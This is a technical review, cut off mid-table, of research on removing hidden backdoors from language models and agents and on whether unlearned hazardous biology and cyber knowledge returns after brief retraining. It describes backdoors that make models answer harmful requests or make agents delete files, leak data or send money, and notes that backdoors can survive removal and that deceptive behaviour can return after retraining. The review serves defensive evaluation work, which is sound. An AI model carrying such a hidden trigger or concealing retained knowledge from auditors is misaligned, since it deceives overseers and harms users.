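*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tests a much wider range of triggers. Its main experiments use backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. One kind of trigger is an inserted string, such as "BadMagic" or a long run of random letters. Another is a style, with the whole request paraphrased to sound like the Bible or Shakespeare, and a third is a particular sentence structure.

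Before trying to remove anything, they asked whether such different triggers do similar things inside the model. They measured the trigger-activated change, which is the average difference that adding a trigger makes to the model's activations. At layer ℓ, for a trigger t and a set of prompts x,

TAC_ℓ(t) = average over x of [h_ℓ(x with t) − h_ℓ(x)],

where h_ℓ is the activation at the last token. The result is a vector, so two triggers can be compared by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

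similarity = TAC_ℓ(t₁) · TAC_ℓ(t₂) / (‖TAC_ℓ(t₁)‖ ‖TAC_ℓ(t₂)‖).

A similarity of 1 means both triggers shift the model's activations in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind had similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different kinds, such as an inserted string and a style, still reached 0.6 to 0.8.

We would expect some similarity because both triggers lead to the same sort of answer. Iwahana and colleagues checked in two ways whether that was the only reason. First, they looked at prompts where the two triggers produced clearly different answers. The similarity stayed high, though only 4 of 99 prompts met this condition. Second, they compared the triggers with an adversarial suffix, a string optimised to make the model comply without any backdoor. On 16 prompts where the suffix and both triggers produced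 closely matching answers, the triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. The samples are small, but both results suggest that the backdoors share something beyond their output.

They then tried the removal. They started with a model that already had an unknown backdoor and planted a known one, using 200 harmful requests that contained "BadMagic" and received compliant answers. To train it away, they used 200 requests containing "BadMagic" paired with refusals. The whole procedure took under nine minutes on one graphics processor. For comparison, they also gave the original model plain refusal training, on harmful requests without any trigger. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

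| Unknown trigger | Success rate at the start | After plain refusal training | After removing the known backdoor | Known trigger at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 83.84% | 57.58% | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 7.07% | 0% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 2.02% | 1.01% |

The known trigger was a fairly good marker. Its success rate ended close to that of the unknown trigger in two cases, and in the third the unknown backdoor kept only a small part of its effect. Plain refusal training did much worse, so the improvement can't have come from refusal practice alone. The comparison doesn't show whether planting the known backdoor was necessary. Training the original model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic", without first planting the known backdoor, would have settled that.

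Some of the 92.93% for Shakespearean style may have had nothing to do with a backdoor, because archaic paraphrase seems to get past refusals largely by itself. Iwahana and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked a standard refusal phrase. In another experiment, they used Bible style as the known trigger. Before they planted that backdoor, Bible-style requests already avoided refusal 83% to 86% of the time in Llama models whose only backdoor used random letters or a sentence structure. The same requests in ordinary wording avoided refusal 3% to 5% of the time in those models.

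Most of these backdoors were LoRA add-ons, which tend to be easier to remove than full-weight ones. Iwahana and colleagues repeated the test with full-weight training on one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the unknown triggers' success rates fell from 82–95% to 2–6%. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, no unknown trigger kept a success rate above about 3%. Each figure comes from a single run on 99 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

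### Different purposes

Every result in the table above depends on the defender having correctly guessed what the unknown backdoor does. Iwahana and colleagues also tested a wrong guess. In this test, they used the same round of training to plant a known backdoor that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid" and an unknown one that, as before, made it comply with harmful requests. They then removed the known one.

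| Model | Known trigger, before and after | Unknown trigger, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 1% | 79.80% → 61.62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% → 2% | 82.83% → 48.48% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 0.5% | 82.83% → 83.84% |

These are clear false negatives. The known trigger had practically stopped working on all three models, but the unknown backdoor on Mistral was as strong as ever. Even the drop on Qwen may partly reflect damage to the model, since its general helpfulness score fell from 5.26 to 4.26 out of 10 during the removal.

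The failure is informative because the two backdoors had much else in common. Both used inserted strings as triggers and came from the same training run. The insult backdoor was not unusually isolated either, because when the unknown backdoor also made Mistral produce the same insult, removing the known one left every unknown trigger working at most 3% of the time. Removal also carried over when both backdoors were meant to spoil a model's arithmetic. Llama's accuracy on maths problems containing the unknown trigger rose from 2% to 70.5%, compared with 72% on problems with no trigger.

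Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the defender knows the attacker's aim, which is a strong assumption for an auditor. They suggest planting several known backdoors with different purposes and removing them all, but note that a language model can produce almost anything, so the list of possible purposes is endless.

### What happens when a second backdoor goes in

Huang and colleagues, at the software company ServiceNow, studied the procedure in tool-using agents built on Qwen3-8B, in a simulated environment with banking, office and everyday tasks. The triggers were features of the situation: the user's location, the range of internet addresses the user connected from, the language of the request, or a formal tone. When the trigger was present, the agent took a harmful action, such as deleting a directory, emailing a file to a stranger or transferring money, then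 returned to the user's task.

They planted an original backdoor, planted the defender's backdoor on top of it, and tested the original before training anything away. The two always differed in both trigger and action, since a defender who knew either would not need this method. There were 115 such experiments:

| Result for the original backdoor | What the original trigger did | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
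| Erased | Hardly ever caused its action | 56 |
| Rerouted | Hardly ever caused its action, but the agent still announced the trigger at least half the time | 19 |
| Partial | Had an effect somewhere in between | 10 |
| Persistent | Still caused its action at least half the time | 15 |
| No result | The defender's own backdoor had failed to install | 15 |

The 56% erasure rate that Huang and colleagues report is a share of the 100 experiments in which the defender's backdoor installed properly. As a share of all 115 experiments, it would be 49%.

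The count of 56 clean erasures may be too high. The rerouted group is named for cases in which the original trigger set off the defender's action instead of its own, which happened at least half the time in 8 of the 19. Huang and colleagues found the same behavior in some of the "erased" cases, where the agent had stopped announcing the trigger but still carried out the defender's action when the trigger appeared.

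Planting a second backdoor as a marker can interfere with the first before anyone has tried to remove either. This is mostly welcome for a defender, but it complicates the interpretation of an experiment. If the first backdoor disappeared during planting, the removal step that followed can be wrongly credited with eliminating it.

Huang and colleagues trained the defender's backdoor away in 40 runs. Its action disappeared in 37 and fell to 1–2% in the other three. In 22 runs, the agent learned to continue the user's task as if the trigger were not there, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of these. In the other 18, the agent learned to announce the trigger, decline the harmful action and then continue, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 14. These runs over-represent cases in which the original backdoor had stopped persisting before the removal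 began, so the removal accounts for only part of the decline.

Backdoors were harder to remove when an attacker planted several at once. When Huang and colleagues added a defender's backdoor to models containing two to four originals, it erased 28 of 78, or about 36%. They then revealed one of the original triggers to the defender. Removing that backdoor directly also made 52 of the 60 others in the same models work less than 5% of the time. Removing the backdoor that responded to a range of internet addresses helped least. In one model, a second backdoor, which sent money whenever the user wrote in French, still worked 100% of the time afterward.

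The similarity of the triggers also mattered. When the original backdoor and the defender's had triggers of the same type, such as two languages or two locations, the original was never in the persistent group after planting, and it was sometimes rerouted. The training data probably contributed to this. Huang and colleagues had taught the agents to write a set phrase when they noticed a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase, such as "Language trigger detected!" Once the defender's training had attached a new action to that phrase, any other language trigger that produced it could also lead to the new action. A backdoor without such a phrase might be harder to take over.

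One small experiment suggests that how well a backdoor survives can depend on details an auditor would never see. Huang and colleagues took five of the original backdoors that had best survived the planting of a second one. They planted each of them again with training examples written by a different model, keeping everything else the same. Both the old and new versions worked 100% of the time at first. After the second backdoor was planted, the old versions still worked 54% to 77% of the time, but four of the five new ones were erased. This is a reason to doubt that a marker will fade at the same rate as its target merely because both start at 100%.

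### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

Because the agents announced their triggers, Huang and colleagues could measure recognition separately from action. In a normal backdoor, an agent that recognises the trigger also acts on it, so it writes the phrase and then deletes the directory. After removal training taught the agents to announce the trigger and decline, the three models they report on still recognised the defender's trigger 100% of the time but no longer took the harmful action.

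This proves that the two can diverge, but not that they usually do. The agents kept announcing the trigger because the training rewarded them for it, and the figure concerns the defender's trigger, not the unknown one. The rerouted cases are better evidence about unknown triggers because the agent kept announcing the original trigger after its action was gone, though nobody had trained it to continue.

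Huang and colleagues also looked for recognition inside the model using the J-lens, a technique that estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce. In one agent, they removed a known backdoor with a formal-tone trigger and then tested the original trigger, an internet address. The agent behaved normally, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted at some intermediate layers. The researchers interpreted this as leftover awareness of the trigger. But before the removal, such words were also prominent in the same agent when the address was harmless. Their presence may show only that the model had learned to check the address, and one example isn't enough to determine which interpretation is right.

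The success rate is the right measure of whether an agent will transfer money today. It may not show how easily somebody could restore the backdoor with a little training, because an agent that still recognises the trigger may need to relearn only the response to it. None of these experiments measured how quickly the behaviour would return.

### Overwriting the unknown backdoor

Rerouting can also serve as a defence. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes it the central step of a method called Locphylax. The defender plants two known backdoors that both produce a harmless phrase, "What can I say". An extra term in the training objective pulls the model's final-layer activations for the two triggers towards each other. This is meant to create a single large region for triggered inputs that also captures unknown triggers. If it works, an unknown trigger produces the harmless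 phrase too, and the defender can then train the model to stop producing the phrase.

Some evidence from inside the models supports this account. In one model, the attacker's backdoor at first depended heavily on layer 5. Disabling single attention heads there reduced the backdoor's success rate by 97.0% on average, compared with 18.9% for heads in layer 7. After the known backdoors were planted, the reductions were 22.1% for layer 5 and 96.0% for layer 7, so the unknown trigger now seemed to work through a different part of the model.

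Across three models and three triggers (a word, a phrase and a long passage), the unknown backdoors still succeeded 4.41% of the time on average. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, the average was 41% on Mistral and about 90% on Llama and Qwen. The method worked less well when the trigger was a sentence structure that made Llama answer harmful requests, with 23.07% of attacks still succeeding. Iwahana and colleagues reduced the success rate of sentence-structure triggers to about 2% with a single known backdoor, but they had matched its purpose to the attacker's, whereas the Locphylax backdoors only produced a stock phrase.

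In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) plant several synthetic backdoors, look for weight changes that recur across them, and suppress the parts of the model where those changes occur. Like the other methods, this approach assumes that an attacker's backdoor will resemble the defender's.

### When the unknown backdoor goes too

In experiments by Iwahana and colleagues, transfer was most reliable when both backdoors had the same purpose, even if one trigger was a nonsense word and the other a literary style. Sharing a kind of trigger was not enough when the purposes differed. On this evidence, an auditor who can match either the purpose or the kind of trigger, but not both, should match the purpose.

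The other two sets of experiments don't fit that rule neatly. Bouger and colleagues removed a French-switching backdoor by training away an uppercase one. In one agent, Huang and colleagues removed a money-transfer backdoor by planting and removing one that leaked a file. These purposes may be more alike than they sound. Switching language and switching case both change the form of a text but let the model continue it, whereas "MY NAME IS BOB" replaces the continuation. In each harmful action, the agent announced a trigger, carried out a fixed task and returned to work. The similarity of the triggers may also explain much of the effect in both studies. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because none of them varied purpose, trigger and training data independently on the same models.

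They do agree that the known trigger's success rate hardly helps to tell whether the unknown backdoor has been removed too. On Llama, the known trigger's rate fell to 1% both when the unknown random-letter backdoor also fell to 1% and when the unknown backdoor stayed at 62%. To be confident that the unknown backdoor is gone, an auditor needs separate reasons to think it resembles the known one.

Both Bouger and colleagues and Iwahana and colleagues note that an attacker who knew about this defence could design a backdoor whose internal effects differ from those of the backdoors defenders are likely to plant. An attacker would have good reason to do this, because removing the planted backdoor might then leave the attacker's in place. Neither group tested such a backdoor.

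## Unlearned hazardous knowledge that returns with brief retraining

Auditors can't test for hazardous knowledge as directly as they can for a backdoor with a known trigger, because the knowledge can come out in answers to thousands of different questions. They instead sample it with a test, usually WMDP, and take a score near 25%, the result of guessing, as a sign that the knowledge is gone. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still gives about 25% as the score of an ideal unlearned model.

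Brief retraining can check whether a low score after unlearning means the hazardous knowledge is gone. The Adaptive-RMU model that Ataee and Triantafillou retrained failed this check because its score returned almost to its original level. However, it is difficult to rule out that the retraining taught the model the answers.

### What a WMDP score measures

The biology questions test background facts, harmless in themselves, about subjects such as virology, viral vectors and bioterrorism. Evaluators usually give the model a question with four lettered options and count the letter with the highest predicted probability as its answer.

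A model can do fairly well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology. They made two stricter versions of the test. The first drops the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second, with 1,076 questions, shows the model each question without any options and compares the probabilities it assigns to the text of each answer.

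A score of 25% may be the wrong target. A model that never learned any hazardous biology could still use the length of the answers as a clue and score well above 25%. An unlearned model that scores 25% might be doing worse than one that never had the knowledge, which would suggest that unlearning changed how the model answers more than what it knows.

### How unlearning lowers the score

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, works on the activations partway through the model. The developer picks a random direction u and trains the model so that hazardous text always produces activations close to a fixed multiple of u. A second term keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. Write h(t) for the activation at token t and h₀(t) for its value in the original model. The loss is then

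Σ over hazardous text ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α Σ over ordinary text ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²,

where c sets how far the activations move and α sets how strongly the method protects ordinary text. On hazardous text, the later layers now receive something close to a constant, so they have little to work with when choosing an answer. Nothing in this loss refers to the facts themselves. A layer that stores a fact can go on storing it, as long as the fact no longer gets through.

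Other methods work on the model's outputs. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = −L_forget + α L_retain.

The first term has no lower limit, so training can go on lowering the probability of the unwanted text long after the model has stopped producing it, and this can wreck the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) was designed to avoid that. If r is the probability the model now gives a text, divided by the probability the original model gave it, the NPO loss for that text is

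(2/β) log(1 + r^β).

The gradient of this loss with respect to the text's log-probability is 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which equals 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less probable, so the push to lower the text's probability weakens. Another method, MaxEnt, trains the model to give every possible next word equal probability on the forget set.

All of these can bring a WMDP score close to 25%. None of the losses measures what information is left in the weights.

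### Relearning from loosely related text

A very small amount of retraining can undo RMU. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP biology. After further training on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

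Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, asked whether public text on related subjects would have the same effect. They used several output-based methods to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then retrained the models on general-knowledge paragraphs related to 15 of the WMDP questions. They made sure that none of the paragraphs directly answered a test question. The test used 70 WMDP questions with the answer options removed, and GPT-4 scored the models' free-form answers out of 10.

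| Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

Removing the multiple-choice options stops a model from scoring by picking the longest answer. But the marks depend on how relevant an answer is to the question, so a fluent wrong answer can still earn them. Gradient ascent in particular can leave a model unable to write readable sentences about the subject, and such a model would gain marks just by writing readably again.

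Hu and colleagues' experiments on harmless material avoid this problem, because success meant producing one exact name. In one, they trained Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels, unlearned them, and retrained the model on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. The retrained model could again supply the name. In another, they used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and models recovered invented book titles that appeared nowhere in the retraining text. The best recovery rates, above 70%, came from models that had undergone only light unlearning, and heavier unlearning made the names harder to recover. More retraining didn't always help. On the invented authors, the recovery rate fell after about 40 steps.

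### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger turned this idea into a systematic test, which works as follows:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, and divide them at random into five groups of 157.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all five groups, with the facts written as plain sentences.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on four of the groups, now written as multiple-choice questions.
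4. Test it on the fifth group, which the retraining left out.
5. Retrain and test the original model in the same way, for comparison.

The held-out group makes the result informative. If auditors retrain a model on a fact and then ask about that fact, a right answer could mean that the model had kept it or had just learned it. But knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help a model work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If training on the first fact brings back the second, the second must already have been in the weights, and the training only undid a general tendency not to output such facts.

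Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with four kinds of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, invented birth years, and WMDP questions. Many of the WMDP questions were near-duplicates or relied on the same information, so they kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They tried three unlearning methods, RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep by no more than 5%.

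The reported recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% in every case.

The 88% recovery rate overstates how much knowledge returned, because some correct answers come from guessing. Suppose the original model scores 64%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of about 56%, but a model with none of the knowledge would score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 39%. Counting only marks above chance, the unlearned model has recovered (56 − 25)/(64 − 25), or about 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

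Deeb and Roger also tried to defeat their own test. They suspected it might work only when a model hides a whole category of facts, so they built a model that hid some people's birth years but gave other people's. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and did the unlearning in the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the hidden birth years fell to 32%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 92%. The test also recovered facts from a model that other researchers had trained to resist further fine-tuning.

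The test can still miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact by a separate change to the model, because undoing some of those changes might not affect the others. The test is also hard to apply to skills. However programming ability is divided, for instance, learning some parts helps with learning others.

### Can retraining teach the answers?

Feng and colleagues argue that many reports of failed unlearning are inconclusive. They took Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU data existed, and trained it on up to 500 of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 of TOFU's invented authors. They then tested it on questions it hadn't seen. The invented authors are unrelated, so the training should not have helped, but accuracy rose significantly. Something in the wording of the questions or options must give the answers away. An auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned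 model would have wrongly concluded that it had kept the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues found the same problem in WMDP by accident. They trained models that had never seen hazardous biology on documents that another model had filled with false biology, hoping to make the models harder to teach. The models' scores often went up. False text can't teach the right answers, so the researchers suspect that it primed the models to exploit cues in the test.

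These results show that holding questions out of the retraining isn't enough, since Feng and colleagues held theirs out too. The auditor also needs to put a model that never had the knowledge through the same retraining. Deeb and Roger did this with the invented birth years. The best score they could get from a model that had never learned them was 31.2%, compared with 92% for the model in which they were hidden, a gap too wide for clues in the wording to explain.

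*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) compares unlearned image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch, with classifiers trained from the start without the removed pictures. Unlearning a set of unusual aeroplane pictures lowered accuracy on them to about 50%. For many unlearning methods, further training on only the other pictures brought it back to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never been trained on the unusual pictures stayed at 50% after the same further training. With typical pictures, the two kinds of classifier behaved alike, because a classifier can recognise a typical aeroplane without having been trained on that particular picture.

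In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until their outputs nearly matched. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. All three would have passed a test of their ordinary outputs, although the bilingual model had kept much of its Korean.

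The objection still partly holds for Deeb and Roger's WMDP questions, because nobody has a copy of Llama 3 that learned everything except hazardous biology to use as a comparison. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the held-out test on Llama-3.1-8B, and an RMU model's biology score rose from 26.7% to 49.8%. A model that always picks the longest answer would score 46% on the full set of questions, though that figure may be lower for the filtered set they used. Another unlearned model in the same study scored only 26.4% after the retraining, so the retraining doesn't teach every model this shortcut, but some of RMU's rebound could still be test-taking skill.

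Whether the knowledge appears to return also depends on how answers are scored. When Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models, WMDP accuracy returned to its original level if they scored the most probable letter, but mostly didn't if they scored the probability of the answer's text, especially after unlearning with NPO. So a recovered multiple-choice score is evidence that the model can recognise the answer, but weaker evidence that it could write it. An auditor worried about what a user could get the model to explain needs to know whether it could write the answer.

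Retraining can also fail to restore knowledge because it was too weak or in the wrong form. Feng and colleagues found that models tended to need fewer retraining examples when these had the same format as the unlearning data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared many retraining settings on the invented authors. It excludes the settings in which no unlearned model recovered anything meaningful, because they don't distinguish robust methods from fragile ones. A flat relearning curve is therefore informative only if the same retraining revives knowledge in another unlearned model.

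### Why the knowledge comes back

*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that unlearning suppresses knowledge without removing it. Suppose the neurons that hold a fact add 5 units of support for the right answer. Erasing the fact would reduce that support to zero, but training could produce the same output by making other neurons contribute −5. The model would stop giving the answer, but any later training that disturbed those other neurons would let the original support affect the output again.

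To look for this, they measured each neuron's influence on the right answer as its activation multiplied by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation:

A = h × ∂P(answer)/∂h.

A neuron has a positive value if it supports the answer and a negative value if it opposes the answer. If unlearning erased the facts, positive influence should fall. In models that had unlearned facts about celebrities, negative influence generally grew much more than positive influence fell.

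Yang and colleagues then retrained Llama-3.2-3B models on a tenth of the unlearned facts and tested them on others. Accuracy on the tested facts rose from 0% to 68% in models unlearned with gradient ascent, 53% with RMU, 18% with NPO and 15% with their own method, which penalises any growth in negative influence during unlearning. The lower figures are hard to interpret. Random answers would score 33%, which was the threshold for forgetting, so a retrained model could get some of these questions right just by guessing differently. Gradient ascent's 68% is well above that rate. Penalising the growth in negative influence reduced recovery, which supports their explanation more strongly than the influence scores do, since those scores only describe what changed.

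Xiao and colleagues give a different account, based on the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant components, which many texts share, make up most of the variation. A long tail of minor components carries more of what is specific to individual texts. They found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of those changes but much less of the changes to minor ones. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change along component k that retraining reverses is

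recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T),

where σ_k² is the variance along that component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining has reversed 90% of a change along a dominant component, it will have reversed only about 2% of a change along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

This would explain why held-out facts come back. Training on some of the facts moves the shared directions back to where they were, which restores access to all the others. Facts that a method had disrupted along their own minor components would not be restored this way.

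Xiao and colleagues tested the idea by changing the unlearning loss to ignore the dominant components, and compared this with ignoring the same number of middle-ranking or random components. After retraining, accuracy on biology was 26.4% with the dominant components ignored, compared with 29.3% and 29.7% for the alternatives. On cybersecurity it was 31.6%, compared with 36.9% and 37.6%. The differences are in the predicted direction but small.

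The two explanations are compatible, since a mechanism that suppresses a whole subject would probably lie along directions that many texts share. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) offers a third explanation for NPO, that the method leaves the model in a narrow minimum of the loss, so small weight changes can move it out. Xiao and colleagues found that a technique meant to widen the minimum helped inconsistently.

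### When little comes back because the model is broken

Slow relearning can also have nothing to do with successful removal. Ataee and Triantafillou's evaluation framework, TRIAGE, helps to tell these cases apart. Besides test scores, it measures how far unlearning has changed the model's sensitivity to different kinds of text. For each weight θ_i, it averages the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts:

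F_i = average of (∂L/∂θ_i)².

The shift is the size of the change in these values across all the weights, as a percentage of their original size. A large shift on hazardous text and a small one on general text would suggest that the method mostly affected its target. A large shift on general text would suggest wider damage.

They retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B under the same fixed budget and measured how much WMDP accuracy each regained, averaged over biology and cybersecurity:

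| Methods | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained, in points | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 0.2% to 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 | The methods had removed almost nothing |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 | The knowledge was still there |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 | The model had collapsed |

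An auditor who looked only at the accuracy regained would rank the first three and last three methods in the table as the most robust. The first three had hardly lowered the score, so there was little to regain. The last three had lowered it to chance, and it stayed there because the models could no longer do most tasks. None of the 11 methods produced a working model with a low score that stayed low after retraining.

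A test of general subjects also reveals a collapse, so an auditor doesn't need the sensitivity measure for that. The measure is more useful for the methods in the middle row. Across all 11 models, those with a larger shift on hazardous text tended to recover more of the knowledge (rank correlation 0.65). A large internal change is therefore not evidence that the knowledge is gone, and on these figures it is weak evidence that the knowledge remains.

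Damaging a model's other abilities doesn't always prevent unlearned knowledge from returning. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until a model's accuracy on material it should have kept fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the dates it had unlearned. A method that appears robust can also have partly damaged the model. *SAUL* (2026) compares several methods tuned to nearly the same WMDP score, about 26%. One of them, built to resist relearning, scored 0.414 on MMLU, while another scored 0.535. When a method that resists relearning also lowers MMLU this much, some of the resistance may come from a general loss of ability.

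### Models that relearn slowly

Models that never had the knowledge are the clearest case of a low score that goes with slow relearning. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents about hazardous biology from the training data. Their stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A looser version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final phase of training. Neither filter noticeably harmed the models' other abilities.

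For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to a model trained on the unfiltered data. Circuit breaking is related to RMU and pushes the activations on hazardous text to be at right angles to their original values. On the stricter multiple-choice test, the circuit-breaking models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones, so by that marker they appeared to know less about the material than models that had never been trained on it. On the version without options, the filtered models did slightly better and were at chance.

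When O'Brien and colleagues trained both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text, the hazardous knowledge quickly returned in the circuit-breaking models, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. They then trained the models on papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training. That much text can teach the subject, so even a filtered model should learn it eventually, and the useful measure is how long it takes.

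These results have limits. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP biology, barely above the score from always picking the longest answer, so the stricter versions of the test matter. Filtering also controls only what a model has learned, so the filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt supplied the relevant passage. No defence in the study withstood further training combined with such a passage.

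Data filtering can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Lee and colleagues get a similar effect by first applying ordinary, superficial unlearning to the model and then training a new, randomly initialized model to copy its outputs. The new model learns only from those outputs, so it has no way to acquire knowledge that never appears in them. In their experiments with Korean and with multiplication and division, such copies relearned the removed knowledge much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

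Copying a whole model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model partway and repairing it by the same kind of copying. The starting weights for the repair are

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α = β = 1 nothing is left of it. Relearning became slower as α increased, and the repair took longer. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the computing power.

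The results on WMDP were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25. It slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they didn't train the copy for long enough, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original model was trained on.

### The best methods of 2026

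The strongest results on the held-out test come from Xiao and colleagues. They started from a method called MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks away from their original directions. To this they added CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the training gradients, and then MCU, their own change to the loss. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining on the other facts:

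| Method | Biology | MMLU | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 65.1 | 57.6% | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 45.5 | 28.7% → 54.6% | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 58.7 | 27.3% → 55.8% | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 64.8 | 20.2% → 37.2% | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.5 | 25.9% → 31.6% | 64.7 |

In the last row, the biology score stays close to chance after retraining. The model has lost almost nothing on general subjects, so collapse can't explain the low score. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU to RMU without CIR only lowered the biology score after retraining from 49.8% to 48.7%. Both techniques steer unlearning away from dominant components, so the pattern still fits Xiao and colleagues' explanation.

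The held-out fifth has fewer than 157 questions in each subject, so the standard error on a single split is at least 3.5 points. A test this small can distinguish 26.4% from RMU's 49.8%, but not from CIR's 29.7%.

Two other methods from late 2026 reduce recovery. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that an NPO model's WMDP biology accuracy rose from 26% to 63% after retraining on 60 samples, but reached only 36% with the paper's defence. The samples came from the forget set, so the retraining may have taught the model some of the answers. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage to RMU, which reduced recovery on WMDP with a small loss of general ability. On the paper's other tests, the protection also held when retraining could change every weight.

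All of these results depend on how much retraining the test allows. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) gives an example involving behaviour rather than knowledge. After retraining on ten examples, one unlearned model behaved deceptively only 2 to 3% of the time, so an audit that stopped there would have passed it. After 25 examples, the rate was 88%. The held-out test on WMDP retrains a model on a few hundred questions at most, far less data than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. A method that keeps the score near chance in the WMDP test could still fail after much less retraining than a filtered model would.

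## Prompts, scans and internal probes that disagree about the same model

Retraining can reveal knowledge that a low test score misses, but it takes time and requires access to the weights. Quicker checks include rewording the questions, scanning the model's outputs for anything unusual, and reading its activations with a probe. For several unlearned models, these checks produce contradictory markers.

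### What a linear probe can read

The usual probe is a logistic regression. An auditor runs many prompts through the model, records the activations x at a chosen layer and word, and labels each prompt according to the property of interest, such as whether a statement is true. The probe estimates the probability that the property holds as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))),

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels. The auditor then tests the probe on prompts left out of its training.

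A probe of this kind only adds up the coordinates of x with fixed weights, so it misses a property that depends on how the coordinates combine. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the property holds when the signs agree. Write y = 1 when it holds and y = 0 when it doesn't. The best weights are those at which (p − y)x₁, (p − y)x₂ and p − y each average zero. With w and b at zero, p is 0.5 for every input:

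| x₁ | x₂ | y | (p − y)x₁ | (p − y)x₂ | x₁x₂ |
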